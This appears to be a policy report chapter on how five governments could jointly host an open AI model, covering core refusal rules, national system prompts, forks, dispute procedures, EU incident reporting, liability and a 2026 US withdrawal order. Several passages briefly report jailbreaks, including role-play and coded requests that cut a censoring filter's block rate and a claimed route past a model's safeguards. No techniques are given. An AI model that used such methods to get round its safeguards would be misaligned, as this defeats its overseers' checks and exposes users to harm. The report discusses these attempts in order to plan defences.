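Existing models give a rough idea of where the line might fall. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program to get a model to list sensitive subjects and test whether it would help with each one. They counted a subject as refused if the model turned down at least half of the requests about it. All four models in the comparison refused to help with weapons and explosives, and three refused to give medical advice. On subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, two refused and two answered. Three of the four models derive from Meta's Llama 3.3, so their agreement on weapons is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated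 models would be. It also reflects companies' choices, and governments may want something else.

Weapons assistance is still the easiest case. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and each has promised never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. By adopting a rule against nerve-agent instructions, the hosts would therefore be keeping a promise they have probably already made. But the core should list particular tasks, because "weapons" is too broad. Many Finns, for example, have ordinary reasons to ask how to store a hunting rifle.

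Political speech mostly belongs in the national layer. Public denial of the Holocaust can be a crime in Germany, while the US Constitution generally protects it, so no single refusal rule suits both countries. Incitement to mass violence is an exception, because the Genocide Convention requires its members to punish direct and public incitement to genocide. D's complaint about the word "massacre" is a national matter, so D can settle it in its own system prompt.

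A single medical answer can need both a common rule and a local limit. Labels in many countries allow an adult 4 grams of paracetamol a day, but in 2011 the maker of Tylenol cut the limit on its best-known US product to 3 grams. The common rule can be that the model never recommends more than the host's health ministry allows, and each ministry can set the number.

| Case | Rule for every host | Choice for each host |
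|---|---|---|
| Weapons assistance | Refuse the listed tasks for making or using chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Firearms, fireworks, pesticides and other goods that local law regulates |
| Political speech | Refuse to help incite mass violence; publish any political instructions to the model | What local law forbids, and how the chatbot describes disputed events and borders |
| Medical advice | Stay within official dose limits; urge emergency care when a life is at risk | The limits, the emergency number, and whether the chatbot advises individuals at all |

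### National system prompts

Public AI invites people to "decide as a community" what its Swiss and Singaporean system prompts should contain, but it has not said who belongs to the community or how members vote. Because Public AI routes requests across borders, it has to choose the prompt based on the user rather than the machine. A Swiss user whose question goes to a computer in Singapore presumably still expects the Swiss rules. Which country's law applies to the answer is less clear, and Public AI lists "jurisdiction-aware handling" among its plans.

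The two layers can easily get mixed in a single prompt. LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5*, a page for people who run models on their own computers, has a prompt for Apertus 1.5 with instructions to refuse violent requests, protect minors and send medical questions to professionals. The prompt also includes instructions to align with Swiss constitutional values and to write German without the letter ß. A Canadian host that copied the whole prompt would adopt these Swiss instructions along with the safety rules.

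An earlier prompt, which Lavrovsky recommended in *system_prompt.md*, makes the shared core easier to separate from the local rules. Most of its groups of rules are labelled with the number of a charter article, but the section on Switzerland is not, so a foreign host can see what to replace. The five hosts could go further and keep two files, a core signed by the steward and a local file that each government writes for itself.

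A prompt may be enough for much of the national layer. In early runs of the Egyptian experiment, jneums found that telling an unmodified model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers further towards Egyptian ones than retraining did. When the survey was in Arabic, the difference between the two methods could have been chance. A host should try a prompt first, because retraining can also weaken a model's refusals, while a prompt does not change the weights. The core needs more protection because users can often get a model to ignore its system prompt. The steward should train the core rules into the weights and add a filter as a backup.

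### The altered versions of DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone change it. The model avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A month later the American search company Perplexity published an altered version called R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them. eWeek reports that, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model restated China's claim to Taiwan, while the altered one discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

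Huawei and Zhejiang University modified the same model in the opposite direction. Chinese regulators require public models to reflect "socialist values", and in September 2025 Huawei announced a version that it said blocked nearly 100 per cent of politically sensitive, toxic and criminal requests. The rate fell to 40 per cent when users disguised their requests with role play or coded text, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project.

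Microsoft made another version that refuses fewer political questions but is stricter about other requests. It trained the model on 110,000 safety and refusal examples and about 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias. Microsoft reports in *MAI-DS-R1* that this version produced less harmful content than either the original or Perplexity's. If that holds up, developers can change a model's politics without weakening its protection against dangerous requests, as a common core with national layers requires. Microsoft also warns that the model's political answers may conflict with local law, and leaves operators to deal with that.

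Each company presented its changes as an improvement. Perplexity's page for *R1 1776* calls the model "unbiased", and Huawei put "Safe" in its model's name. None of them needed DeepSeek's consent, and a steward would have no more control over what governments do with the shared weights than DeepSeek has over these companies' versions.

Perplexity's version also had a fault that the company's tests missed, because they used a copy that stored each weight in 16 bits, while the live service ran an 8-bit copy, which takes half the memory. Rager and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter version refused questions on ten groups of subjects that the 16-bit copy answered. Perplexity had fixed its service by 8 April 2025. When two hosts disagree about what a version does, somebody should test the service that the public uses, because a government may sincerely believe it has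 removed a restriction that is still there.

### How much the core should cover

Supporters of a strong core argue that exempting one government puts people in all five countries at risk, because someone who wants nerve-agent instructions needs only one host that gives them. A strong core could also protect people from their own governments. A ministry that runs a country's most popular chatbot could hide a massacre with one line in a system prompt. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, people have a freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers", subject to some limits, such as those needed for national security. If the hosts leave political speech to each government, taxpayers in B may help pay for censorship in D.

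Supporters of national discretion ask who would write the universal rules. The AI Alliance promises Tapestry's participants, "Your values shape your model", and wrote in June 2026 that a culture's own customs and practices "must govern model output". In Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), Martin Tisné argues that almost no country can afford to build every part of an AI system, but that people need AI that fits their own history and culture. He therefore wants countries to share what they can and adapt it to their own needs. On this view, a core that three governments could expand at will would recreate the dependence on outsiders that the hosts joined together to escape.

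Tapestry's architecture gives every participant the weights and the means to retrain them, so it favours each host's discretion whatever the members decide. Nguyễn wants to protect sovereignty "through the architecture and not just policy", but only policy can protect a common core. If D breaks a core rule on its own servers, the other hosts can respond once they find out, but they can't prevent it.

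That is a good reason to keep the core short and test it strictly. It should cover the listed weapons tasks, incitement to mass violence and immediate danger to life. On other political questions, a duty to publish the system prompt would at least let journalists in D see what their government has told the chatbot to say. People who want the core to guarantee free speech will find this inadequate. They have more influence before a government joins, because the hosts can refuse a government they expect to use the chatbot for censorship. That government could still download the model, but it would not have the others' money or the shared name.

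### What software forks show

If the hosts cannot settle a dispute, one of them may fork the model. It would then maintain its own version and stop following the official one. Nobody has forked a model that several governments maintain, so the best evidence comes from software.

In December 2014 several of the main contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, left to start a fork called io.js. The Register (2015) reported that they wanted a formal technical committee and less influence for Joyent, the company in charge. The fork was soon more active than the original and released new versions every week. By February 2015 Joyent had announced a foundation with its own technical committee, according to InfoQ (2015). Node.js reported that the two projects' committees then met roughly every other week. In May the io.js committee voted to rejoin, according to CIO's *Reunited*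 (2015), and the first combined version came out in September.

In Free Software Magazine's *Interview with Mikeal Rogers*, Rogers, who represented io.js, explained that under the settlement, regular releases would follow the fork's rules, while Joyent's more cautious approach would continue in older versions with long-term support. The dispute had been about who made the decisions, so Joyent could end it by sharing control. Sharing control would do less to resolve a dispute in which a government objects to the model's answers about its army.

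OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Within days, developers of the OpenBSD operating system forked OpenSSL to create LibreSSL and began deleting old code. Some later flaws in OpenSSL did not affect LibreSSL because its developers had removed the faulty code. OpenSSL also improved, with new funding from technology companies that was probably prompted more by Heartbleed than by the fork. Users of LibreSSL sometimes found that other programs were written for OpenSSL. Alpine Linux, which had switched to LibreSSL, switched back in 2019.

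Licence changes split both Terraform and Redis. Terraform is a tool for setting up cloud computers, and in August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, adopted a licence that restricts competing products. Opponents built OpenTofu from the last open version. They cannot simply copy HashiCorp's later code, including its security fixes. In April 2024 HashiCorp accused them of doing so, which they denied. Redis, a database, changed its licence in March 2024, and within days developers launched a fork, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis brought back an open-source licence in May 2025, but by then Valkey had its own developers and users, and it continued. A steward that reverses an unpopular decision after a year may be too late to reunite the project. If the hosts release every fix under the same permissive licence, both sides of a split can at least keep using each other's work.

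Operators can refuse a change and stay on the same network, as some did in a dispute over Bitcoin. In October 2025, a new version of Bitcoin Core, the program most operators use, raised the default limit on one kind of extra data in a transaction from about 80 bytes to about 100,000. Some operators feared spam and illegal images and moved to Bitcoin Knots, which kept a stricter limit. By that autumn, Knots ran on roughly a fifth of the publicly visible computers on the network, although one person can run many of them.

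The currency did not split that year, because both programs still accepted the same blocks of transactions. But the people who refused the change could not keep the data out, because a transaction has to reach only one miner (an operator that adds blocks) willing to include it. Similarly, a host that refuses an update can follow its own rule but cannot make the others follow it.

### When one country's law removes a maintainer

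When Linux removed Russian maintainers in October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman cited "various compliance requirements" in a note with the change, not a technical disagreement. He wrote that the developers could return "if sufficient documentation is provided", but did not specify the law or the documents. Linus Torvalds refused to reverse the change. Several days later, another maintainer, James Bottomley, explained that the rule applied to people whose employers were under US sanctions.

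The developers could still download the kernel, but had lost their official role in reviewing changes to it. At least one, Serge Semin, published a farewell message, and Russia's digital ministry discussed building a separate Linux community. American law could apply to an international project because the Linux Foundation and many of the maintainers are in the United States. Bottomley's later explanation was much more useful than the original note because people could learn from it which rule applied and whether it covered them.

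Suppose the steward for the five hosts is based in country B, and B imposes sanctions on country D, another host. D could probably still download the public weights, since sanctions laws often exempt published material. But the steward's staff might have to stop warning D about flaws that aren't yet public or helping its engineers. The founding agreement can't override B's law, but it can require the steward to name the law, do no more than it requires, apply for any exemption and tell D how to regain its role. The agreement should also assign every important part of the model two maintainers in different countries, so that repairs continue if one has to leave.

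### A procedure for disputes

This proposed procedure for correcting the official weights has not been tried on a shared model. Its time limits run from when the technical team sends the hosts its proposed correction. If people are already exploiting the flaw, the board has seven days to decide, including the time needed for the steps before its decision.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
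| Written objection | Any host; it gives its evidence and the smallest change it would accept | Day 3 |
| Interim fix | The technical team keeps the emergency filter running | 14 days at a time, if three hosts renew it |
| Independent test | A host that neither made the fix nor objected to it, with questions from both sides | Day 20 |
| Decision | The board, which publishes its reasons once any embargo ends | Day 30 |
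| Outside test and second vote | The board, if any two hosts ask | Day 60 |
| Install, decline or fork | Each host | 14 days after the final vote |

Suppose the corrected weights block the nerve-agent prompt, and the team finds that needless refusals of pesticide questions have risen by two percentage points in D's language, which is within the limit for release. But the team translated its test questions from English. D's farm advisers write their own questions and find a rise of seven points. D objects, attaches the advisers' questions, and asks the team to bring the rise below three points.

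C then runs both sets of questions on the old and new weights. If it confirms D's result, the team can add ordinary farming questions to the training examples and retrain the model while the filter protects users. Many disputes should end at this step, because nobody wanted the model to refuse farmers' questions. If C finds no problem, the board can vote with better evidence than two governments' competing claims.

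D may still lose the vote and refuse the new weights. Because the nerve-agent rule is part of the core, D has to protect its users another way, such as by keeping the filter. If D's service then passes the shared safety tests, it should keep the shared name. Otherwise the 30-day deadline in the fine-tuning policy applies.

The massacre dispute would end much sooner, because D's preferred wording needs four votes to enter the official model. A host that wants to add something to the core should also need four votes. Unless four governments agree that a rule should bind everyone, it remains a national choice.

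### Leaving and coming back

A host that decides to fork should give 90 days' notice and help remove its own signing key before it leaves. Changing the list of keys takes four signatures. If D leaves without signing, A, B, C and E all have to sign to remove D's key, and one absent official could delay them. D gives up its vote because it no longer runs the model the others are voting on, but it can stay on as an observer.

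The fork needs a new name. If D kept the old one, people would struggle to tell which flaws and fixes apply to which version. Joyent held the Node.js trademark, which is one reason the developers who left could not call their version Node.js.

D should still receive secret reports of flaws that its version may share. In June 2014 OpenSSL's developers gave Linux distributors a few days' warning of a serious flaw. The LibreSSL team, whose code came from OpenSSL, complained that nobody had warned it. Redis and Valkey did better in October 2025, when they released patches on the same day for a severe flaw in code they had both inherited. Even if D disagrees with the board, it should keep its access for as long as it installs fixes promptly, keeps reports secret and passes on the flaws it finds.

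Both sides should also keep using the same safety tests. The steward can publish most of the questions and keep the rest private, running those on D's service itself so that D cannot train its model to pass them. D can keep contributing questions in its own language. If the two sides stop comparing results, each may conclude that the other's model is dangerous, and nobody will be able to check whether either is right.

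Rejoining after a fork is harder for a model than it was for Node.js, whose developers could compare two sets of code and combine them. After a year of separate training, merging D's weights with the official ones might damage both. D would probably have to adopt the official weights and repeat its own fine-tuning on them, though it could still bring back its training examples, test questions and engineers. The founding agreement should restore D's vote, without a new vote on whether to forgive it, once its service passes the current tests and it has paid its share of new repairs.

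### When the threat of a fork helps

A host's threat to fork can sway the steward, but only if the host could afford to carry it out. Suppose repairing one flaw costs €400,000 and the hosts share the cost in proportion to their traffic, with D and E together paying €80,000. If D and E left and did their own repairs, they would pay the full €400,000, five times as much. The cost to A, B and C would rise by only a quarter, so the steward could probably ignore the threat.

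A is in a stronger position. If it left, its cost would rise from €160,000 to €400,000, and the other four would have to find another €160,000 between them. After losing a vote, A could threaten to leave to get its way. The smaller hosts can counter this only if they are ready to continue together without A. They would pay two-thirds more, which is expensive but possible.

Threatening to fork works best when the steward can grant what the unhappy host wants. Joyent could share control of Node.js, and a slow steward can hire more engineers or publish its test results. But if one government wants the official model to output a claim that another government considers false, the steward cannot satisfy both, and repeated threats would only take up time that the engineers need for repairs. A national system prompt usually settles such a dispute with much less effort.

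A fork does the most damage when engineers are scarce. Suppose the steward has 12 engineers, each of whom can fix one flaw a month, and nine flaws arrive every month. Together they keep up easily. If they split into teams of eight and four, and each team has to fix all nine flaws in its own version, the larger team falls behind by one flaw a month and the smaller one by five. After six months, the smaller team's users have 30 unfixed flaws. If the teams share every fix, and adapting a fix to the other version takes a third as much work as making it, the 12 engineers can just keep up, but none are free for an emergency.

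## Responding to incidents and answering for harm

A model that confuses milligrams with millilitres has a flaw, which leads to an incident if a parent follows the model's advice and a child ends up in hospital. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury, loss of property, infringement of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. The hosts can keep a flaw secret for a few days while they prepare a fix, but during an incident people may need a warning within hours.

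### From detection to review

A host often learns of an incident from somebody else. Its logs record what the chatbot answered but not what the user did next, so the first sign may be a call from a hospital, a bank or the police. Each host should give these organizations a phone number that somebody answers day and night.

The host then has to save the evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers that information about the lead-up to an incident can easily be lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it. The host should save the conversation and record which weights, adapter, filter and system prompt were in use. It can do this only if it keeps conversations for a while, which users may dislike. The American company Anthropic required customer data for its model Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could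 investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that this had "real costs" with customers.

One named person should lead the response. If only one host has the problem, that host appoints the lead. Once a second host may have it, the steward's technical team should take over, with a deputy in another country. The lead decides who runs which test and when the hosts next speak, but cannot order a government to switch anything off.

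Each host contains the harm on its own service before anyone attempts a repair. It can block one subject, remove the chatbot's access to a tool, return to an earlier version or suspend the service. If a chatbot starts making wrong changes to housing-benefit records, removing its permission to edit them stops the damage in minutes, though the model remains faulty. Suspending the whole service makes sense when nobody yet knows how far the fault extends.

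The affected host should warn the others before it has proof, because they probably run the same weights and a false alarm wastes only a few hours of their work. How much it tells the public depends on the harm, because details of a working jailbreak would help attackers. If the model has recommended the wrong dose of a drug, attackers can't use that information, so the host should announce the error the same day and try to reach people who have already received the advice.

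The team then repairs and releases the model as it would for any other safety update. Afterwards the hosts should publish what happened, how many people it affected, and what each host did and when. Someone who did not run the response should review it within about 30 days, and the team should add a check for the fault to its release test.

If all five governments act, they can stop the harm on every official service, but they can only warn the owners of private copies. The steward can email registered downloaders and ask Hugging Face to put a notice on the download pages of the model and its derivatives. A clinic with its own copy may still miss the warning, so the lead's announcements should name the services that are safe again rather than say that "the model" is safe.

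### What EU law requires the hosts to report

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Neither article would normally apply to a public information chatbot that runs a model the size of Apertus. Other EU laws cover security failures and leaks of personal data.

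| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Position of the five hosts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty for an ordinary chatbot; high-risk rules mostly start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Provider of the model | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets days | No duty for a model below the threshold, unless the Commission designates it |
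| Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers | Maker of a commercial digital product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Probably none, but a company selling a product built on the model may have to report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, open-source stewards | Body that supports open software meant for commercial use | The same, for flaws under attack in software it helps to develop | Possibly, from December 2027 |
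| General Data Protection Regulation | Body that decides how to use the personal data | 72 hours | Yes, for each EU host, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk |

The steward would probably be the model's provider. A host that builds a chatbot on the model and launches it under its own name is the chatbot's provider, and also its deployer because it uses the chatbot in its own work. If a ministry instead buys the chatbot from a company, the company is normally the provider and the ministry is only the deployer. If the chatbot is a high-risk system, the ministry would still have to report a serious incident to the company and the authorities.

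A chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit is not usually high-risk, but a tool that decides who gets the benefit is. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the delay to the high-risk rules also covers the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. Article 73 therefore has little to apply to until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that public authorities' systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This extra time is for systems already in use when the rules start, so an existing chatbot would have longer to comply than a new one.

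Incident reports could also go to different authorities. Under the changes Orrick describes, the EU's AI Office supervises a system if the same provider, or group of companies, made both the system and the model behind it. The Office would therefore receive the reports if the steward ran its own chatbot. If three EU governments each build a high-risk system on the steward's model, they will probably report to three national authorities, and nobody at EU level may notice that the three systems share a fault.

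The reporting duty for models would fall on the steward and applies only to models with systemic risk. Apertus is below that threshold, but a larger successor could easily cross it and would then lose the open-source exemption too. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives a signatory two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the disruption.

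The steward might argue that the AI Act does not apply to it. The Act covers models supplied free of charge, but only if the provider supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity", and a body funded entirely by governments may not engage in any. The Swiss team published EU documentation with Apertus anyway, and other stewards should probably do the same, because companies that build products on the model will ask for the documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), if a steward outside the EU forbids use of its model there and a company puts the model into a European product anyway, the company becomes the model's provider.

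The same overview lists model recalls among the powers the AI Office has had since August 2026. A recall could end all use of a closed model in Europe. For the shared model, it could stop the steward from offering downloads and perhaps stop EU hosts from serving the model, but the private copies would remain.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially. Manufacturers have to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They don't have to report harm that involves no security problem, such as harm from bad medical advice.

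A government that modifies software only for its own use is not putting a product on the market, and publishing free software without making money from it generally does not count as commercial activity. The five hosts are therefore unlikely to be manufacturers. The steward could become one if it charged for the model or sold essential security updates.

The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. They must write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. Authorities cannot fine them for breaking these rules. The article that creates these duties takes effect on 11 December 2027. The five hosts' steward could qualify because companies may build products on the shared model.

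The serving software plainly counts as software under the Act, but it is less clear whether the weights do. The Act defines software as computer code, and the weights are a file of 70 billion numbers that contains no instructions in the usual sense. The steward should prepare to report flaws in both, since a national authority can ignore an unnecessary report.

These gaps mean that EU law might require a report within 72 hours if a chatbot leaks a citizen's address, but no report if its advice leads to a child being poisoned. To fill them, the hosts should promise in their founding agreement to tell one another about any serious harm within two hours of confirming it, and their own regulators within two days. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The agreement should include the same assurance, because otherwise officials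 will delay calling the other hosts until they have consulted their lawyers.

### Should responsibility follow control?

*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. The owner of a fraudulent site that runs on Drupal is responsible for that site, while the Drupal project is responsible for properly handling reports of security holes in Drupal. For AI models, this would make the developer answer for testing and release, the builder of a product for what it lets the model do, and the user for deliberate misuse.

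The principle suits the five hosts because it puts the duty on whoever can still prevent the harm. The steward would answer for the official weights and the tests it ran on them. Each host would answer for its own prompt, filters and fine-tuning, and for how soon it installs a fix. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want responsibilities to reflect actual control, along with access to information and the ability to respond. These last two factors protect E, which may control its own servers but should not be blamed for a danger the steward knew about and did not mention.

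The objection to dividing control is that everyone can blame somebody else. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Suppose C's chatbot tells parents the wrong dose of a medicine for their child. C blames the weights, the steward replies that its version passed the tests before C fine-tuned it, and the company that made C's filter says nobody asked it to check medicines. Each statement may be true, but to find out, the parents would need access to the logs and training records, as well as an expert witness.

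Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, cites studies suggesting that complicated chains of developers lead to responsibility "falling through the cracks". The Drupal founder also accepts that open weights make it harder to say who is responsible.

The hosts can answer much of the objection by separating who pays the victim from who bears the final cost. The host whose service caused the harm would pay first, under its own country's law. It would then recover money from the steward or another host if that party controlled what went wrong, and an arbitrator would settle any disagreement. The parents would deal with one government, in their own language, and the organisations, which can afford a dispute, would argue about the weights among themselves.

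Users of private copies would get nothing from this arrangement, though some will have a claim against a company. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and do not require the victim to prove negligence. They exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software. A person who downloads the shared model directly will probably have nobody to sue.

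### Immunity, caps, insurance and a fund

State immunity may stop a victim from suing. If D's chatbot harms somebody in Britain, D could claim that British courts have no power over it. Britain's State Immunity Act removes that protection for death or injury caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom. But D's servers and staff are in D, so a court would have to decide whether an answer that appeared on a screen in Leeds was an act in the United Kingdom. The hosts should give up immunity for claims of death, injury and damage to property. Governments have a fair reason to keep foreign judges away from their policies, but that reason is weak when the dispute is about whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose.

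A steward with the immunity of an international organisation would make matters worse. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and nearly 10,000 people died. American courts held that the UN was immune, so the victims could not sue it there. In 2016 the UN announced a plan to raise $400 million for Haiti, but donors gave only a small part of that.

Capped liability, as in the EU's digital consortium, can leave some of victims' losses unpaid. The European Commission requires the Paris consortium to carry insurance, which could cover the difference, but it sets no minimum amount. Cover may also be hard to find. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The hosts should get a written quotation before they rely on insurance.

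A joint compensation fund would work better for the five hosts, because governments can promise to refill it. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects goes further: when two states launch an object together, a victim state can claim the whole loss from either, and the launching states divide the bill between themselves. For oil spills, the shipowner pays up to a limit and a fund pays some of the loss above it. These treaties show how to divide a bill, but they don't show how to prove a claim over an AI model's advice, because damage from satellites and tankers is easier to trace.

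A fund can also make hosts careless. Suppose the hosts pay into it in proportion to traffic and E's chatbot causes €3 million of harm. E would bear only 8 per cent of the cost, or €240,000. If E had to pay the first fifth of every claim itself and the fund paid the rest, its total would be

€600,000 + 0.08 × €2.4 million = €792,000,

which is 26 per cent of the harm. A host that declines an emergency measure should pay all of any harm that the measure would have prevented. Without this rule, the other governments would be insuring E's refusals.

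### The withdrawal order of June 2026

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

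The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the danger.

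The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreigners from all countries. Export law covers the release of technology, but a Fable user never receives the weights. The department eased the order on 26 June and lifted it four days later. While in force, the order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

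A similar order could not withdraw a model hosted in five countries. Suppose A is the United States, the steward is in B, and D and E rent computers from an American cloud company. The order could stop A's service and make the cloud company cut off D and E. Those services together answer 60 per cent of hosted requests. B and C would keep running the weights they already have, and D and E could resume service once they found other computers. Private copies would keep working, including those in the United States.

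American law also protects published weights more than it protects a hosted service. The article in the Harvard Law Review notes that export rules exempt software already distributed widely, and open weights fit that exemption much better than Fable does. Gomes explains that the January 2025 US rule that tried to control model weights excluded publicly released ones. The government never enforced that rule and formally repealed it this November, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Thorlin's *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

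Washington could still apply pressure. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. For the five hosts, these include unreleased weights, confidential fixes, American engineers and new chips. The November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-owned companies that file certain reports. A host in Malaysia may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud company, which Washington can order to cut off service.

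Like sanctions, an order could leave the model running but stop its repair. Besides appointing maintainers in two countries, the hosts should keep copies of the steward's training examples and tools in both. They should also ask A's government in advance whether its rules allow American engineers to share confidential fixes abroad. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the unpublished US framework for advanced models prevents sharing those models with foreign governments.

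Whether this counts in the open model's favour depends on who was right in June. If the danger was as serious as Sacks said, switching Fable off protected people everywhere, and nobody could have switched an open model off everywhere. If Anthropic was right, millions of users lost a service because of a misunderstanding. *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said the episode would make foreign customers more reluctant to commit to American AI.

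### How much governments have practised together

Few governments have regular arrangements for handling AI incidents together. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that 7 had fairly stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises, while 16 had them for monitoring risks. Many countries may therefore be able to spot a problem but have no settled way to warn others. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it would have missed secret arrangements.

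Information sharing has progressed further. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents, after two exercises with companies and other governments in 2024. The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in February 2025, and the Commission's draft guidance says the EU will align with it where possible. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement covers companies, so a group of governments with an open model would need its own.

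The international network of government AI institutes ran a joint test of AI agents in 2025. This gave the institutes practice in comparing results, but not in working under pressure from ministers and hospitals during an incident. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest learning from public health, where the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise in April 2026 rehearsed the movement of information and staff across borders. No government appears to have published the results of an incident exercise for an open model that several countries host.

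The five hosts could start with a simple exercise in which C calls the steward at 2 a.m. on an unannounced date to report an invented incident. The team would record how long each host takes to answer, find its logs and block a subject. If each host's duty officer has an 80 per cent chance of answering within an hour, and their absences are unrelated, all five hosts will answer in time only 33 per cent of the time. Giving every officer a deputy who is equally likely to answer, and whose absences are also unrelated, raises the chance that all five hosts answer in time to 82 per cent.

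### The first 72 hours

In this invented incident, a recent update has made the model confuse two strengths of children's paracetamol. The hosts have already agreed that the model's dosing advice must never exceed official limits.

| Hour | Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital tells C that three children took overdoses after their parents followed its chatbot's advice. C checks the saved conversations and declares an incident | C's digital minister |
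| 1 | C blocks questions about children's medicines and warns the public | C's digital and health ministers |
| 2 | C calls the steward. The technical team names a lead, who telephones every host | Head of the technical team |
| 4 | A suspends its whole service | A's digital minister |
| 6 | E asks the model 60 dose questions in its own language, finds no error and declines to suspend. It sends the others its results | E's digital minister |
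| 8 | The team decides not to restore the previous version, which still has the nerve-agent flaw, and starts work on a filter. The steward warns people with private copies | Head of the technical team; steward's director |
| 24 | Two key holders sign the filter. A, B, C and D install it, and A reopens. E declines it because it would block its rural night clinics | The team for the filter; each host's minister for using it or not |
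| 36 | B tries 300 questions in E's language and finds six dangerous answers | B's testing institute |
| 44 | E installs the filter and gives the clinics a printed dose table | E's digital and health ministers |
| 72 | The board hears objections, keeps the filter and appoints an outside reviewer. The hosts publish a first report | The board |

E made an understandable decision at hour 6, but its test was too small. If 2 per cent of answers are dangerous, as B's test suggests, a test of 60 questions will miss the problem 30 per cent of the time. E could have kept the service open and blocked only dose questions until it had better evidence.

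A's choice was more cautious but much more disruptive. If 1 request in 200 concerns children's medicines, A turned away 199 other people for each one it might have protected. Closing the service was reasonable for the first few hours, when nobody knew whether adult doses were wrong too. After that, A could have reopened with a block like C's.

Multiplying each host's share of requests by the hours before it contained the fault gives

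0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.12 × 24 + 0.08 × 44 = 14.2 hours.

B and D account for 8.9 of those hours because they waited for the team's filter, although neither refused anything. If both had blocked the subject at hour 4, the total would have fallen by 7.4 hours, compared with 3.2 if E had done so. Every host should therefore have a ready-made block for subjects such as medicines, so that an official can switch it on without waiting for an engineer.

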